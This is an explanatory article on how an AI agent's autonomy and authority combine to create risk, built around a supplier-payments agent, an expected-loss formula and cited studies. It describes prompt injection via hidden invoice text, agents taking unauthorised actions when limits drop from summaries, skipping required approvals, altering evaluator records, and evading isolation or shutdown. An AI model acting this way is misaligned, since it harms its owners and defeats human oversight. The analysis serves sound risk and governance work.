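# Autonomy and authority in AI agents: how the two combine to create risk, and when an agent should have both

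## What are an AI agent's autonomy and authority, and why keep them apart?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions in pursuit of a goal. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. An agent can open the accounting system and pay an invoice, while a chatbot explains how to pay it. Organisations already give agents jobs such as document processing, customer queries and work on production code, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government.

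How much harm an AI agent can do depends heavily on its autonomy and its authority, both of which its owner decides. Autonomy is how far the agent chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding, approving or checking them. Authority is the range of actions the agent may take, as set by the data, tools, accounts and sums of money open to it. The two call for different restraints. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends permissions and boundaries to limit the range of actions, and human oversight and controls on behaviour to manage independence. A company that confuses the two can easily tighten the wrong one, for example by adding approvals when the problem was that the agent could reach the payroll.

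### The agent, its tools and a payments example

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of "AI agent". OpenAI defines agents as systems that accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, and Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and tool use. Under both definitions, an agent has a good deal of autonomy, which makes it awkward to describe one that must ask before each step.

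Reid and colleagues use a more neutral test. They count a system as an agent if it runs a loop in which it plans how to make progress, acts on its surroundings, observes the result and repeats. The software around the model, which they call the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in. A tool is a function the agent can call through the harness, such as a database search or a bank transfer. The harness can also hold approval checkpoints, where the loop stops until a person accepts the next action. The tools and checkpoints are both outside the model, so a company can change either without changing the model.

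A company might use an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads the invoices they email, compares each with the purchase order and pays the supplier from the company's bank account. The company must choose whether to require human approval, meaning that a clerk must accept each payment before the agent makes it, or to let the agent pay alone. It must also choose whether to cap a single payment at $500 or at $200,000.

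| | Limit of $500 a payment | Limit of $200,000 a payment |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves each payment | Low autonomy, low authority | Low autonomy, high authority |
| The agent pays without approval | High autonomy, low authority | High autonomy, high authority |

The model, the tools, the invoices and the agent's skill with them are the same in all four settings. Two more terms describe that skill. Capability is what an agent can do well if allowed. Reliability is how consistently it does a given kind of task correctly and within its limits. Reid and colleagues make the same distinction between succeeding under given conditions and succeeding every time over repeated trials. They note that language models fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, misstate their own confidence and react to small changes in wording. An agent might therefore be capable of reading a badly scanned invoice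 in a foreign currency and still misplace a decimal point in one out of every few hundred invoices.

These properties can change independently. Switching to a better model makes the agent more capable without changing its payment limit, and raising the limit to $200,000 doesn't make the agent more capable. Reliability can fall without any change by the company, for example when a large supplier redesigns its invoices. A failure may start with a mistake, a misread instruction, a manipulated input or a goal in the agent that differs from the user's. The word "fault" covers all of these.

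### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and grades it by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and suggests steps | Plans and drives the work |
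| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works on its own share of the tasks | Edits the plan, shares out tasks, can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback and direction, can pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, signs off, clears obstacles |
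| 5 | Observer | Plans, acts and works round obstacles alone | Reads the activity log, holds an emergency off-switch |

The central claim of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. To show this, the paper describes one imaginary agent at different levels of autonomy, keeping its model, tools (screen navigation, web browsing, code execution, document writing) and computer the same. In each case, the user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT. At level 1, the user opens a browser and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent drafts a research plan and rewrites it when the user wants the data analysis postponed. At level 5, the user receives a finished report with code and charts, without having had any say during the work.

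The claim holds for restricting agents, since a developer can always make a very capable agent ask first. Feng and colleagues point out that a rather weak agent can also run unattended on a narrow, simple task. But they grant that capability can influence autonomy, and this influence is hard to avoid at high levels of autonomy, because an agent that works alone and fails isn't much use. It shows in the measure of autonomy that their paper, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposes. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement until the agent reaches a set accuracy. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This procedure finds the highest level of autonomy at which the agent can reach that accuracy. A company may choose a much lower level for its payments agent, and that choice, more than the agent's potential, determines whether a clerk sees a payment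 before it goes out.

A clerk who approves the agent's payments has the role of approver, which puts the agent at level 4 out of 5 even in its "low autonomy" setting. Without the approval step, the clerk becomes an observer with a log and a way to switch the agent off. The label "low" fits only the payment itself, because the agent reads, matches and prepares everything alone. It therefore helps to set autonomy separately for each action, as the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a template for security teams that deploy agents, recommends. A single agent can then read invoices unattended while a person approves whatever it pays.

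### The parts of authority

Authority has a longer history in computing than autonomy does. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out a vocabulary for permissions and a principle for granting them. Their glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading a file as opposed to writing to it. Permissions for an agent that acts in the world need finer classes than read and write. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* has five: read, write, send, spend and delete.

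The classes differ in how much harm a mistake does and in reversibility, which is how far, how fast and at what cost someone can undo the action. A wrong read changes nothing, though it may expose private data. Nobody can take back a sent message. A change counts as a write if the agent can restore the earlier state itself, in the same system and without a saved copy, and as a delete otherwise. Disabling a user account is therefore a write, because the agent can switch the account back on, while purging a mailbox is a delete even if the company keeps backups. The template doesn't let a backup turn a delete into a write, because the record would then be wrong if the backup failed.

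Authority depends on which systems the agent can reach, as well as what kinds of action it can take. The payments agent may have access to one mailbox for invoices or to every mailbox in the company. Authority also depends on how much money the agent can move, which can be limited per payment, per day, or both. With a $500 limit per payment but no daily limit, the agent can still move $50,000 by sending a hundred payments.

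It also matters whose identity the agent uses. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives permissions the principal, and treat it as the unit of accountability. If the payments agent logs in as the clerk, the bank's records can't show which of them made a payment, a problem the bank can avoid by giving the agent its own account.

The last part is the authority to grant or expand authority. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "propagation" for when a principal that has access to something passes that access to another. Agents can do this when they start other agents and hand over their credentials. If the payments agent can also raise its own limit, $500 is only its starting limit, and it could end up with a much higher one.

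Saltzer and Schroeder recommend least privilege, which means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job needs. Saltzer (1973) credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, an earlier note on a time-sharing system. Under this principle, the payments agent should have access only to the invoice mailbox, pay only approved suppliers, and have a payment limit near the size of an ordinary invoice.

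The principle is harder to follow for an agent than for an ordinary program. A programmer can list the files that a payroll script opens, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so whoever sets it up has an incentive to grant every permission it might need. It is easy to grant broad permissions and then tell the agent in its instructions to use only some of them. AWS rejects relying on instructions alone and recommends fixed controls outside the agent, which still hold when someone manipulates the model. Telling the payments agent never to pay more than $500 makes a larger payment less likely, but the agent could still make one unless the bank enforces the limit.

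### How effective authority outgrows the grant

An agent's effective authority is what it can actually do, which may be more than anyone meant to allow. The most obvious cause is inherited credentials. A payments agent that uses a clerk's login can do whatever the clerk can do, including things nobody considered when setting it up. If the clerk can edit supplier records, the agent can change a supplier's bank account number. When a colleague then approves a genuine invoice from that supplier, the money goes to the wrong account, and no payment limit would prevent this because the amount is correct.

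Roles that are too broad have a similar effect. According to the *Security Autonomy Matrix*, Outlook has separate permissions for sending mail and for reading and writing it. Gmail has a send-only permission, but its broader permissions combine sending with reading, so a company that uses one of them to let its agent read invoices also lets the agent email suppliers in the company's name. Permission to run code is broader still, since one script may read files, send email and delete records.

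A subtler route is the confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer rights gets to act for them. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a "nearly true" account of an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The operators had given the compiler the right to write files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because the compiler had the right to write there.

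Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using. The user therefore got the benefit of the company's rights. The code for writing debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler a new permission for an unrelated purpose, which is an uncomfortable precedent for agents that are given new tools every few months. Hardy's remedy was to replace bare file names with tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to write to it. The user could then hand over tokens only for files they had the right to write to.

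AWS warns of the same problem in agents that have more permissions than the people who use them. An employee who isn't authorized to make payments might ask the payments agent to make one. If the agent checks only its own permissions, the payment goes through, so anyone who can message the agent can effectively make payments up to its limit.

That includes people outside the company. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an agent reads, so that it acts for someone other than its user. A fraudster with no login or rights in the company might add small print to an invoice telling the agent that the supplier has moved banks. Hardy's compiler received the file name as a file name, but a language model takes in its user's instructions and the invoice text together, and may follow either. The *Security Autonomy Matrix* points out that the hidden text can trigger any action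 the agent can take on its own, including searches through data the task didn't require. What the fraudster can gain depends on the agent's authority, while its autonomy determines whether a clerk has a chance to notice before it acts.

### Other names for the two dimensions

The literature on agents uses several other words for authority, and some of them also cover autonomy. AWS uses "agency" to mean the scope of actions a system is "permitted and enabled" to take, which is close to authority, and observes that an agent may have much agency with little autonomy, or the reverse. But AWS illustrates the term by contrasting a system that follows a workflow set by people with one that decides for itself how to reach a goal, which is a difference in autonomy. For Feng and colleagues, agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which the available tools limit. Their example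 of low agency with high autonomy is an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, uses the word to mean goal-directedness, which concerns neither permissions nor supervision.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, prefer the term "efficacy" for an agent's power to perceive and causally affect its environment. In their example, a financial adviser that executes trades worth millions of dollars has more efficacy than one that only recommends them. They grade efficacy from E.0 to E.5 by combining the agent's degree of control with the kind of environment it acts in. An agent with limited control over physical objects gets E.3, and so does one with more control that acts only through human intermediaries.

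Efficacy is a reasonable measure of potential impact, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present it as a rough guide that needs refining. It is less suited to separating authority from autonomy. Its definition includes capability, so a better model could raise an agent's efficacy without any change to its permissions. A human intermediary also lowers efficacy, but a person who must decide or act before anything happens limits autonomy too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy separately, from A.0 to A.5, on a scale adapted from self-driving cars. The approving clerk in the payments example could therefore lower the agent's rating on both scales.

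Writers on risk often call authority "access". Saltzer and Schroeder define access as the ability to make use of information stored in a computer system, which fits reading the invoice mailbox better than spending $200,000. Their glossary also includes "capability", a word whose meaning differs between the two fields. In AI, it means a skill, but in computer security it means a piece of authority, in the form of an unforgeable ticket that entitles its holder to use some object, like the tokens in Hardy's remedy.

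## How do autonomy and authority combine to cause harm?

A fault in an AI agent causes harm only if the agent attempts a harmful action, no person or automatic check stops it, the action takes effect in a system the agent can reach, and nobody undoes the damage. Preventing the fault or intervening at any later step prevents the harm or limits it.

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues from the time of GPT-4, describes a hypothetical user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the agent could have required approval, the user could have refused to let the agent buy things, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

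The chain is a model for sorting causes. There is evidence for its individual links, but not for the chain as a whole. Autonomy and authority affect different parts of the chain.

| Link | Effect of more autonomy | Effect of more authority |
|---|---|---|
| A fault arises | Errors build up over longer unchecked runs | More tools and sources give attackers more places to plant instructions |
| The agent attempts an action | More actions, at higher speed | Actions that were impossible become possible |
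| A check stops it or doesn't | People have fewer chances to step in | None, unless the agent can alter the check |
| The action takes effect | Little direct effect | Larger sums, more people and more systems |
| Someone undoes the damage or doesn't | People notice later | Some of the new actions are irreversible |

### Evidence for each link

Faults come in several kinds, and an agent that resists one kind may be prone to another. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 sets of tests for unsafe behaviour in agents. They distinguish risks such as harmful requests from users, prompt injection, wrong inputs to a tool (such as the wrong account for a transfer) and agents that meet a target in a way their owner would forbid. They also ran twelve models on four of the test sets and found no evidence that models which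 ranked well on one ranked well on the others. A single fault rate is therefore unlikely to describe a company's agent adequately.

Autonomy affects faults mainly through the number of steps an agent takes between human checks. Shavit and colleagues warn that errors which are rare at each step can compound over a long sequence until failure becomes likely. If each step independently has a 0.2% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 10% over 50 steps and 63% over 500. Real steps aren't independent, because an agent may correct an early error or base all its later steps on it.

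On long runs, an agent can also lose the limits it was given. Its working memory has a fixed size, so when a task outgrows it, the software around the model replaces the history with a summary, which may keep the goal but omit the limits. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five models ordinary office and engineering jobs in simulated workplaces, such as sorting a mailbox or managing a software release. In some runs the summary left out the limits on what the agent was allowed to do, and in some the environment also offered an action that was technically possible but unauthorised. The agent always had a permitted way to finish the job. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent did something unauthorised that had a real effect in the simulation. Each cell covers 300 runs.

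| | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent still has its limits in view | 0% | 9.33% |
| Summary has dropped the limits | 0% | 55% |

The zeros in the table follow from the design, since an agent can't take an unauthorised action that doesn't exist, but they show why removing authority is so dependable. It works however confused the agent is. Telling the agent its limits helped a great deal but left 28 violations in 300 runs. In a further ten workplaces, where the unauthorised action was always available, the same models committed no violations in 250 runs when they could see their limits, but broke them in 62% of runs when they couldn't. How well instructions protect against violations seems to vary with the job. Urgency mattered much less, as adding deadlines and similar pressure raised the overall violation rate by only 3.2 percentage points.

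Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their results don't show how often a real summary would omit them. They also didn't vary whether a person approved each action. The experiment is therefore evidence about faults and authority. It bears on autonomy only indirectly, because an agent on a long unattended run is more likely to need summaries.

Human approval works only if the person understands the action. Shavit and colleagues point out that a user who must approve many actions has to decide quickly and may lack the context to judge them. A second AI system can monitor the agent faster than any person could, but a hidden instruction that hijacks the agent may also hijack a monitor that reads the same text. Two checks that each catch 80% of faults would let 4% through if they were independent, but 20% if they missed the same faults, which is no better than one check alone.

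Once an action goes through, the agent's authority determines how much harm it can do. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for judging agents' actions, distinguishes the harm in the action itself from the number of people, files or services it touches and from how much else depends on the thing it changes. Transferring $500,000 instead of $500 increases the harm in the action itself, while sending a leaked password to a thousand people instead of one increases the number of people it touches. A payment limit restricts only the harm in the payment itself, so a payments agent with a low limit may still be able to email every supplier the company has.

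*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that help to run computer networks, states as a design rule that autonomy makes failures more severe. But authority also rises every few levels on the survey's scale of autonomy, as agents move from reading data to changing the network. This added authority could account for most of the extra severity. The survey calls the rule qualitative and includes no measurements that separate the effect of autonomy from that of authority.

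Whether anyone can undo the damage depends largely on the kind of action, and an agent's authority determines which actions it can take. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, gives a search an irreversibility weight of 0 and a permanent deletion a weight of 1. It also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake, which can take longer when the agent has more autonomy. A bank may be able to recall a payment on the day the agent makes it but not a month later, when someone reads the log. Shavit and colleagues therefore suggest that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval.

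### A formula for expected loss

Banks estimate the expected loss on a loan by multiplying the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the money the bank would then lose and the amount outstanding. If a $100,000 loan has a 2% chance of default and the bank would lose half the money, the expected loss is $1,000. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two US Federal Reserve System economists writing in their own name, adapt this formula to agents. They multiply the chance of a harmful action, its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the harm reaches.

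The causal chain leads to a similar formula in which checks and recovery have terms of their own:

**expected loss = N × Σ p(1 − c)s(1 − u)**

N is the number of actions the agent takes in some period. For each kind of fault, p is the chance that an action has that fault, c is the chance that someone or something catches it in time, s is the loss if the fault takes effect, and u is the share of that loss that people later undo. Σ means adding up the product for every kind of fault. Autonomy mainly changes N and c, authority mainly changes s, and both can change u.

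Suppose the payments agent makes 1,000 payments a month, 0.2% of them (two a month) are faulty, and reviewers catch 80% of the faulty ones. Every uncaught fault costs the full payment limit, and the company recovers nothing. These numbers are invented, and the last two assumptions are deliberately harsh. An average of 0.4 faulty payments a month get through with approval, compared with two without it.

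| Expected loss a month | Limit of $500 a payment | Limit of $200,000 a payment |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk approves each payment | $200 | $80,000 |
| The agent pays without approval | $1,000 | $400,000 |

Removing approval adds $800 a month at the low limit and $320,000 at the high one. Raising the limit adds $79,800 a month when a clerk approves payments and $399,000 when nobody does. Autonomy and authority therefore interact, in that the cost of giving the agent more of one depends on how much it has of the other.

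Removing approval multiplies the loss by five at either limit, so autonomy and authority interact only when the loss is measured in dollars. A manager who hears only that approval prevents 80% of losses therefore can't tell whether it is worth paying for. If the clerk's time costs $4,000 a month, approval saves $800 a month at the low limit, which is less than it costs, and $320,000 a month at the high one.

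The company can reduce its loss without a better model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends narrowing authority and adding points of observation, because both reduce expected harm even if the agent fails as often as before. In the payments example, lowering the limit from $200,000 to $500 cuts the loss by a factor of 400, while halving the fault rate cuts it by a factor of two and might take months of engineering. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of the lower limit, since an agent that can't pay large invoices is also less useful.

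### Why averages over faults mislead

Assuming that every fault costs the full payment limit overstates the loss from ordinary mistakes. If the agent misreads a $400 invoice as $700, the company loses $300 whether the limit is $1,200 or $200,000. But a fraudster who plants an instruction in an invoice will ask for as much as the agent can pay, so raising the limit greatly increases the loss from fraud without changing the loss from the misread invoice.

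Suppose that 1.9 of the two monthly faults are mistakes costing $300 each and 0.1 are frauds that take the full $200,000. Without approval, mistakes cost $570 a month and fraud costs $20,000, even though mistakes are nineteen times as common. A clerk who approves payments might catch 90% of the mistakes but only 20% of the frauds, because a forged invoice looks genuine. Mistakes would then cost $57 a month and fraud $16,000. The clerk would catch more than 86% of all faults but prevent only 22% of the loss.

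A company that tests its reviewers on past errors, most of them ordinary, could easily measure a catch rate of 86% and apply it to every kind of fault. The formula would then put the remaining loss at about $2,800 a month, when it is about $16,000. Each kind of fault needs its own catch rate in the formula, and the rates for rare, expensive faults are the hardest to estimate.

A monthly average also doesn't show how large the loss in a single month can be. In the original four-setting example, the agent with approval and a $200,000 limit has an expected loss of $80,000 a month, but it loses nothing in about two months out of three and at least $200,000 in each of the others. A company with $150,000 in the bank may not survive the first of those losses.

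Nagaraj and Lee explain that banks deal with this by holding capital, money set aside for losses well beyond the expected amount. They argue that nothing equivalent exists for agents in general. Capital works because money can make up for a loss of money, so a company can hold reserves against wrong payments but not against sending its customers' medical records to a stranger.

### How autonomy and authority raise each other

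The formula treats autonomy and authority as two dials that stay where the company sets them. Either one can move the other.

An autonomous agent may acquire more authority. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, grade autonomy from 0 to 4 and reserve the top grade for systems that can acquire resources, start other agents or modify their own deployment. Each of these is a way of gaining authority, so autonomy and authority are hard to separate at the top of their scale. An agent can also make use of other people's authority. Shavit and colleagues describe an agent that may not take some action but may send email, and that persuades someone else to take the action for it. For example, a payments agent with a $500 limit could write to the treasurer about an urgent invoice for $50,000. This could happen without any plan to escape the limit, because the agent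 has an invoice to settle and is allowed to ask for help.

Authority can also weaken the checks on an agent. If the payments agent can edit the field that marks an invoice as approved, the clerk's approval is optional. Ying and colleagues tested agents in a simulated job where they were preparing to return a company's live software to an earlier version. The instructions required the agents to wait for approval from the person in charge of the release, but nothing in the system enforced this. The agents went ahead without approval in all 25 runs where the summary of their work left out the requirement, and waited in all 25 where it stayed in view. In another simulated job, agents could alter the record that evaluators would use to judge their work in 100 of 200 runs, and did so in 4. The value of c in the formula therefore depends partly on the agent's authority, which can let it get past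 the check.

Autonomy and authority most commonly increase together because a company grows confident in its agent. In the safest of the four settings, where the agent needs approval and has a limit of $500, two months in three pass without a loss. After a quarter without losses, the company may decide that the agent has proved itself, dismiss the reviewers and raise the limit in the same week. Dismissing the reviewers alone would increase the expected loss from $200 to $1,000, and raising the limit alone would increase it to $80,000. Doing both increases it to $400,000, even though the agent is as reliable as it was before.

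Competition adds to the temptation. Shavit and colleagues observe that an agent can succeed on average while failing in rare but important cases, and firms under pressure may miss or ignore those failures. In their example, a software company believes its rival lets agents write code unsupervised and feels obliged to do the same. Both end up with code that attackers can exploit, though each would have preferred to go slower.

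Caution can work in the opposite direction. Nagaraj and Lee describe a principle from bank supervision that scrutiny of a model should increase with the size and irreversibility of the decisions it drives. A company that follows this principle will add checks whenever it adds authority, so the two factors will tend to offset each other. Which tendency prevails depends on management rather than on any property of the agent.

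*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) claims more broadly that greater autonomy changes the structure of the risks as well as their size. In the formula, autonomy can add new kinds of fault to the sum, such as an agent forgetting a limit halfway through a task. It can also make faults occur together. If a supplier redesigns its invoices and the agent starts misreading the total, it will misread every invoice from that supplier. A clerk who approves payments will probably stop the agent after the first few. Without a clerk, the number of wrong payments depends on how fast the agent works and how long it takes somebody to complain.

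### The objection to multiplying risk factors

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject any universal formula that multiplies capability, autonomy, access and other factors into one measure of risk. They argue that it would hide the differences between ways of causing harm and imply that harm requires every factor at once, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. As counterexamples, they note that a brief action can have lasting effects, a system with little autonomy can help a malicious user, and a system with no tools can do damage through people who act on what it writes. They propose a separate function for each route to harm, and the one for human misuse does not include autonomy. They assign no numbers to any of these functions.

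This objection to multiplying a rating for autonomy by a rating for authority is sound. Ratings can also overlap, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's do. In *Recursive Governance* (2026), removing human confirmation could raise an agent's scores for both potential impact and autonomy, so multiplying them would count one change twice.

The expected-loss formula is less exposed to this problem, because its factors are probabilities and losses, and low autonomy doesn't make any of them zero. The agent whose every payment needs a clerk's approval still loses $80,000 a month at the high limit, because clerks miss a fifth of the faults. The formula also covers misuse. If the person giving the approvals wants the harm, c is zero for that kind of fault unless somebody else is checking, and approval offers no protection however many times the agent asks. Li and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o, a model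 from 2024, completed about half of the harmful tasks that users set it, without any trick to get round its safety training.

The multiplication also doesn't require the factors to be independent. However closely they are related, the chance that a fault occurs and escapes detection equals the chance that it occurs times the chance that it escapes if it occurs. Sienicki and Sienicki use this rule of probability themselves when they write the risk of permanent ruin through a catastrophe as the chance of the catastrophe times the chance of ruin given the catastrophe. The result is wrong only when someone uses the wrong conditional probability, as with the clerk's average catch rate.

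Harm from a system without tools is a more difficult case. Suppose an agent can only advise the treasurer. It has no permissions, so s appears to be zero, yet the treasurer may follow bad advice and lose $200,000. The formula can cover this case if effective authority includes what the agent can bring about through people who follow its advice. That is a reasonable reading of the term, but it means that a list of the agent's permissions is not enough to work out its effective authority. Anyone doing so would also need to know what share of its advice the treasurer follows without checking, and that share may grow as the advice proves useful.

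An agent with high autonomy and low authority can also lose a lot of money if it makes enough payments. The unattended agent with a $500 limit loses an average of $1 per payment. At 400,000 payments a month, which a large marketplace might well make, it loses as much as the unattended agent with the $200,000 limit. The $500 limit applies to each payment, so without a daily limit the agent can still spend a large total.

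Toh and Jain rate AI systems on capability, autonomy, the consequences of the domain, and usage and safety, to decide who may have access to them. They don't multiply the ratings but assign each system a tier based on its highest one. This avoids the zero problem, because a low rating on one axis can't cancel a high rating on another. But they place very autonomous systems in a high tier because autonomy "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction", and a rule based on the highest rating can't capture that effect. Applied to the payments agent, the rule could put three of the four settings in the same tier, although their expected losses range from $1,000 to $400,000 a month. The rule suits a regulator who wants to be sure of missing nothing, but a company deciding whether to pay for a reviewer needs to multiply.

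### From a local loss to a catastrophe

Even a loss of $400,000 a month would ruin only the company that lost it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) discusses a larger-scale risk called loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. According to the report, the systems would need abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans, and a tendency to use them. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is and how severe it would be. A large accident differs from loss of control because it could do great damage without any agent evading oversight, but several of the same conditions contribute to both.

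Autonomy and authority can combine to cause harm when faults strike many copies of an agent at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each run the unattended payments agent with the $500 limit, and their combined expected loss is $1 million a month. If the faults are independent, the actual total will be close to that every month, and each company will bear a small share. If instead all the agents use the same model and its faults come from a common cause, nothing happens in 499 months out of 500, and in the remaining month every payment goes wrong. The expected loss is still $1 million a month, but it comes as a single loss of $500 million about once in 42 years. Nagaraj and Lee prove a general version of this result. Adding more agents that use the same model doesn't spread the risk, because they are all exposed to the same faults.

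The shared weakness has been observed. Shavit and colleagues cite evidence that a hostile prompt that corrupts one language model often works on others with similar training. The size of the joint loss is less certain, because Nagaraj and Lee chose their parameters for illustration and did not calibrate them to a real deployment or market. Real companies also differ in their permissions, suppliers and banks, which would reduce some of the common exposure.

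The agents would also need to have authority in systems that other systems depend on. Electricity supports communications, which support finance, logistics and the emergency services. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how a failure can spread along such connections and then hamper its own repair, as when a communications failure slows the engineers trying to fix it. The dependence is well known, and they cite models in which coupled networks are more fragile than separate ones. But it is a conjecture that an agent's fault would set off such a cascade and get past the backup suppliers and emergency procedures that usually contain one, and supporting it would take evidence about the particular network.

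There is some direct evidence that agents extend their own authority. Ying and colleagues cite evaluations and real deployments in which agents got round isolation controls or reached resources they had no permission to use. In their own experiment, agents took unauthorised actions with no attacker present and no conflict between the agent's goal and its owner's. Accumulating authority that nobody can revoke would go much further than overstepping once. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the relevant evaluations and concludes that present and near-term models may have some of the properties relevant to loss of control. It rates the plausibility of loss of control on current evidence as weak, but attributes that rating to immature evaluation methods and warns against taking it to mean that the risk is low.

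The last condition is that people lose the means of recovery. In a local accident, u is often well above zero, because the bank can recall the payment or engineers can restore a backup. It may fall as accidents get larger. Shavit and colleagues imagine a loan-approval chatbot that fails in 1% of cases, with a few employees to handle the failures. When a common fault brings down every instance, those employees can't cope and lending stops. The company would have had trouble justifying more staff beforehand, because it didn't seem to need them for daily operations.

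Switching the agents off helps only if something else can do their work. Shavit and colleagues compare a deeply embedded agent to the banking system or the electric grid, which nobody can shut down without very serious losses. They also note that an agent may be hard to shut down if it has copied itself to computers its operator can't reach. Sienicki and Sienicki add that stopping one component may not stop the larger process if other systems have already acted on its output. They think independent backups, people who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed procedures for taking it over can help keep a shutdown practical.

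Nagaraj and Lee prove that if review can't intercept an irreversible action, neither detection nor reversal can hold down the risk of irreversible harm. That leaves only prevention, such as removing the dangerous permission. Their assumption is realistic for an agent that works unattended and finishes before anyone looks, but too pessimistic for one that must wait for approval, because a clerk can intercept a payment by refusing it. The result therefore applies best to agents with both high autonomy and high authority.

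Failure to recover from a catastrophe by some date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for a separate argument for each further claim: that humanity dies out, that civilisation can never rebuild, or that people permanently lose their influence over the future. They treat these outcomes as possibilities to examine and give no probability for any of them. People could also lose this influence without any accident, if institutions hand over one decision after another for good reasons until they no longer have the knowledge or the organisation to take them back. This loss would not show up in the causal chain, because no single action along the way need be a fault.

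## How are agent deployments sorted into quadrants, and where do real ones fall?

Splitting autonomy and authority each into low and high gives four quadrants. A company with dozens of agents can use the quadrants to decide which agents need an approval step, tighter permissions or both. Autonomy is low for an action if a person must approve it before it takes effect, and high otherwise. Authority is low if the agent's worst possible single action would cost its owner no more than a chosen amount, and high otherwise. If the company with the payments agent chooses $10,000, a payment limit of $500 counts as low authority and a limit of $200,000 as high.

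| Quadrant | Payments agent | Another deployment | Typical failure | Controls that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy, low authority | Clerk approves, $500 limit | Calendar assistant that asks before sending an invitation | The user accepts a wrong suggestion | Access to one calendar, a simple log, quick approval |
| High autonomy, low authority | No approval, $500 limit | Monitor that checks servers and alerts an engineer | The agent repeats a small mistake many times | Caps on totals and speed, review of a sample |
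| Low autonomy, high authority | Clerk approves, $200,000 limit | Agent that changes live servers once an engineer agrees | The engineer approves a harmful change that looks routine | Approval of the exact change, gradual rollout, automatic reversal |
| High autonomy, high authority | No approval, $200,000 limit | Security agent that cuts off suspect computers and accounts | A wrong or manipulated decision takes effect at once in many systems | Limits enforced outside the agent, a second check on each action, an independent off-switch |

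The calendar assistant is an example from AWS. If it makes a mistake, its user has to reschedule a meeting, so elaborate controls would take more work than they save. The server monitor is common in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's models, found a group of agents running routine health checks with very little human direction. The monitor can't break a server, but it can send a false alarm every five minutes until the engineers mute it and miss a real outage.

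The two deployments with high authority come from *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The server agent applies each change to 5% of the systems first, checks the result, and reverses the change if more than 0.1% of operations fail. Its permission to change live systems expires after four hours. A $200,000 payment can't be tried on a small scale first, so the payments agent depends more heavily on the clerk. Holding large payments for a day before releasing them might be the closest substitute.

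Huang's security agent acts without human approval because attackers can finish before a person responds. A second agent checks its decisions before they take effect, and security managers hold a hardware off-switch. If the agent's confidence falls below 85%, it switches to a mode with more supervision. This last control is weak unless someone has checked the agent's stated confidence against its results. Huang calls these real-world examples but doesn't name the organisations, so they are more useful as illustrations of what fits each quadrant than as evidence of how well the controls work.

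### What published schemes put on their axes

AWS sorts agents into four scopes. An agent in Scope 1 can only read. In Scope 2 it can make changes if a person approves each one, in Scope 3 it acts without approval once a person has started it, and in Scope 4 it starts itself. AWS defines agency (close to authority) separately from autonomy, but gives both the same level in each scope, from none in Scope 1 through limited and high to full in Scope 4, so no scope fits an agent with high agency and low autonomy, or the reverse.

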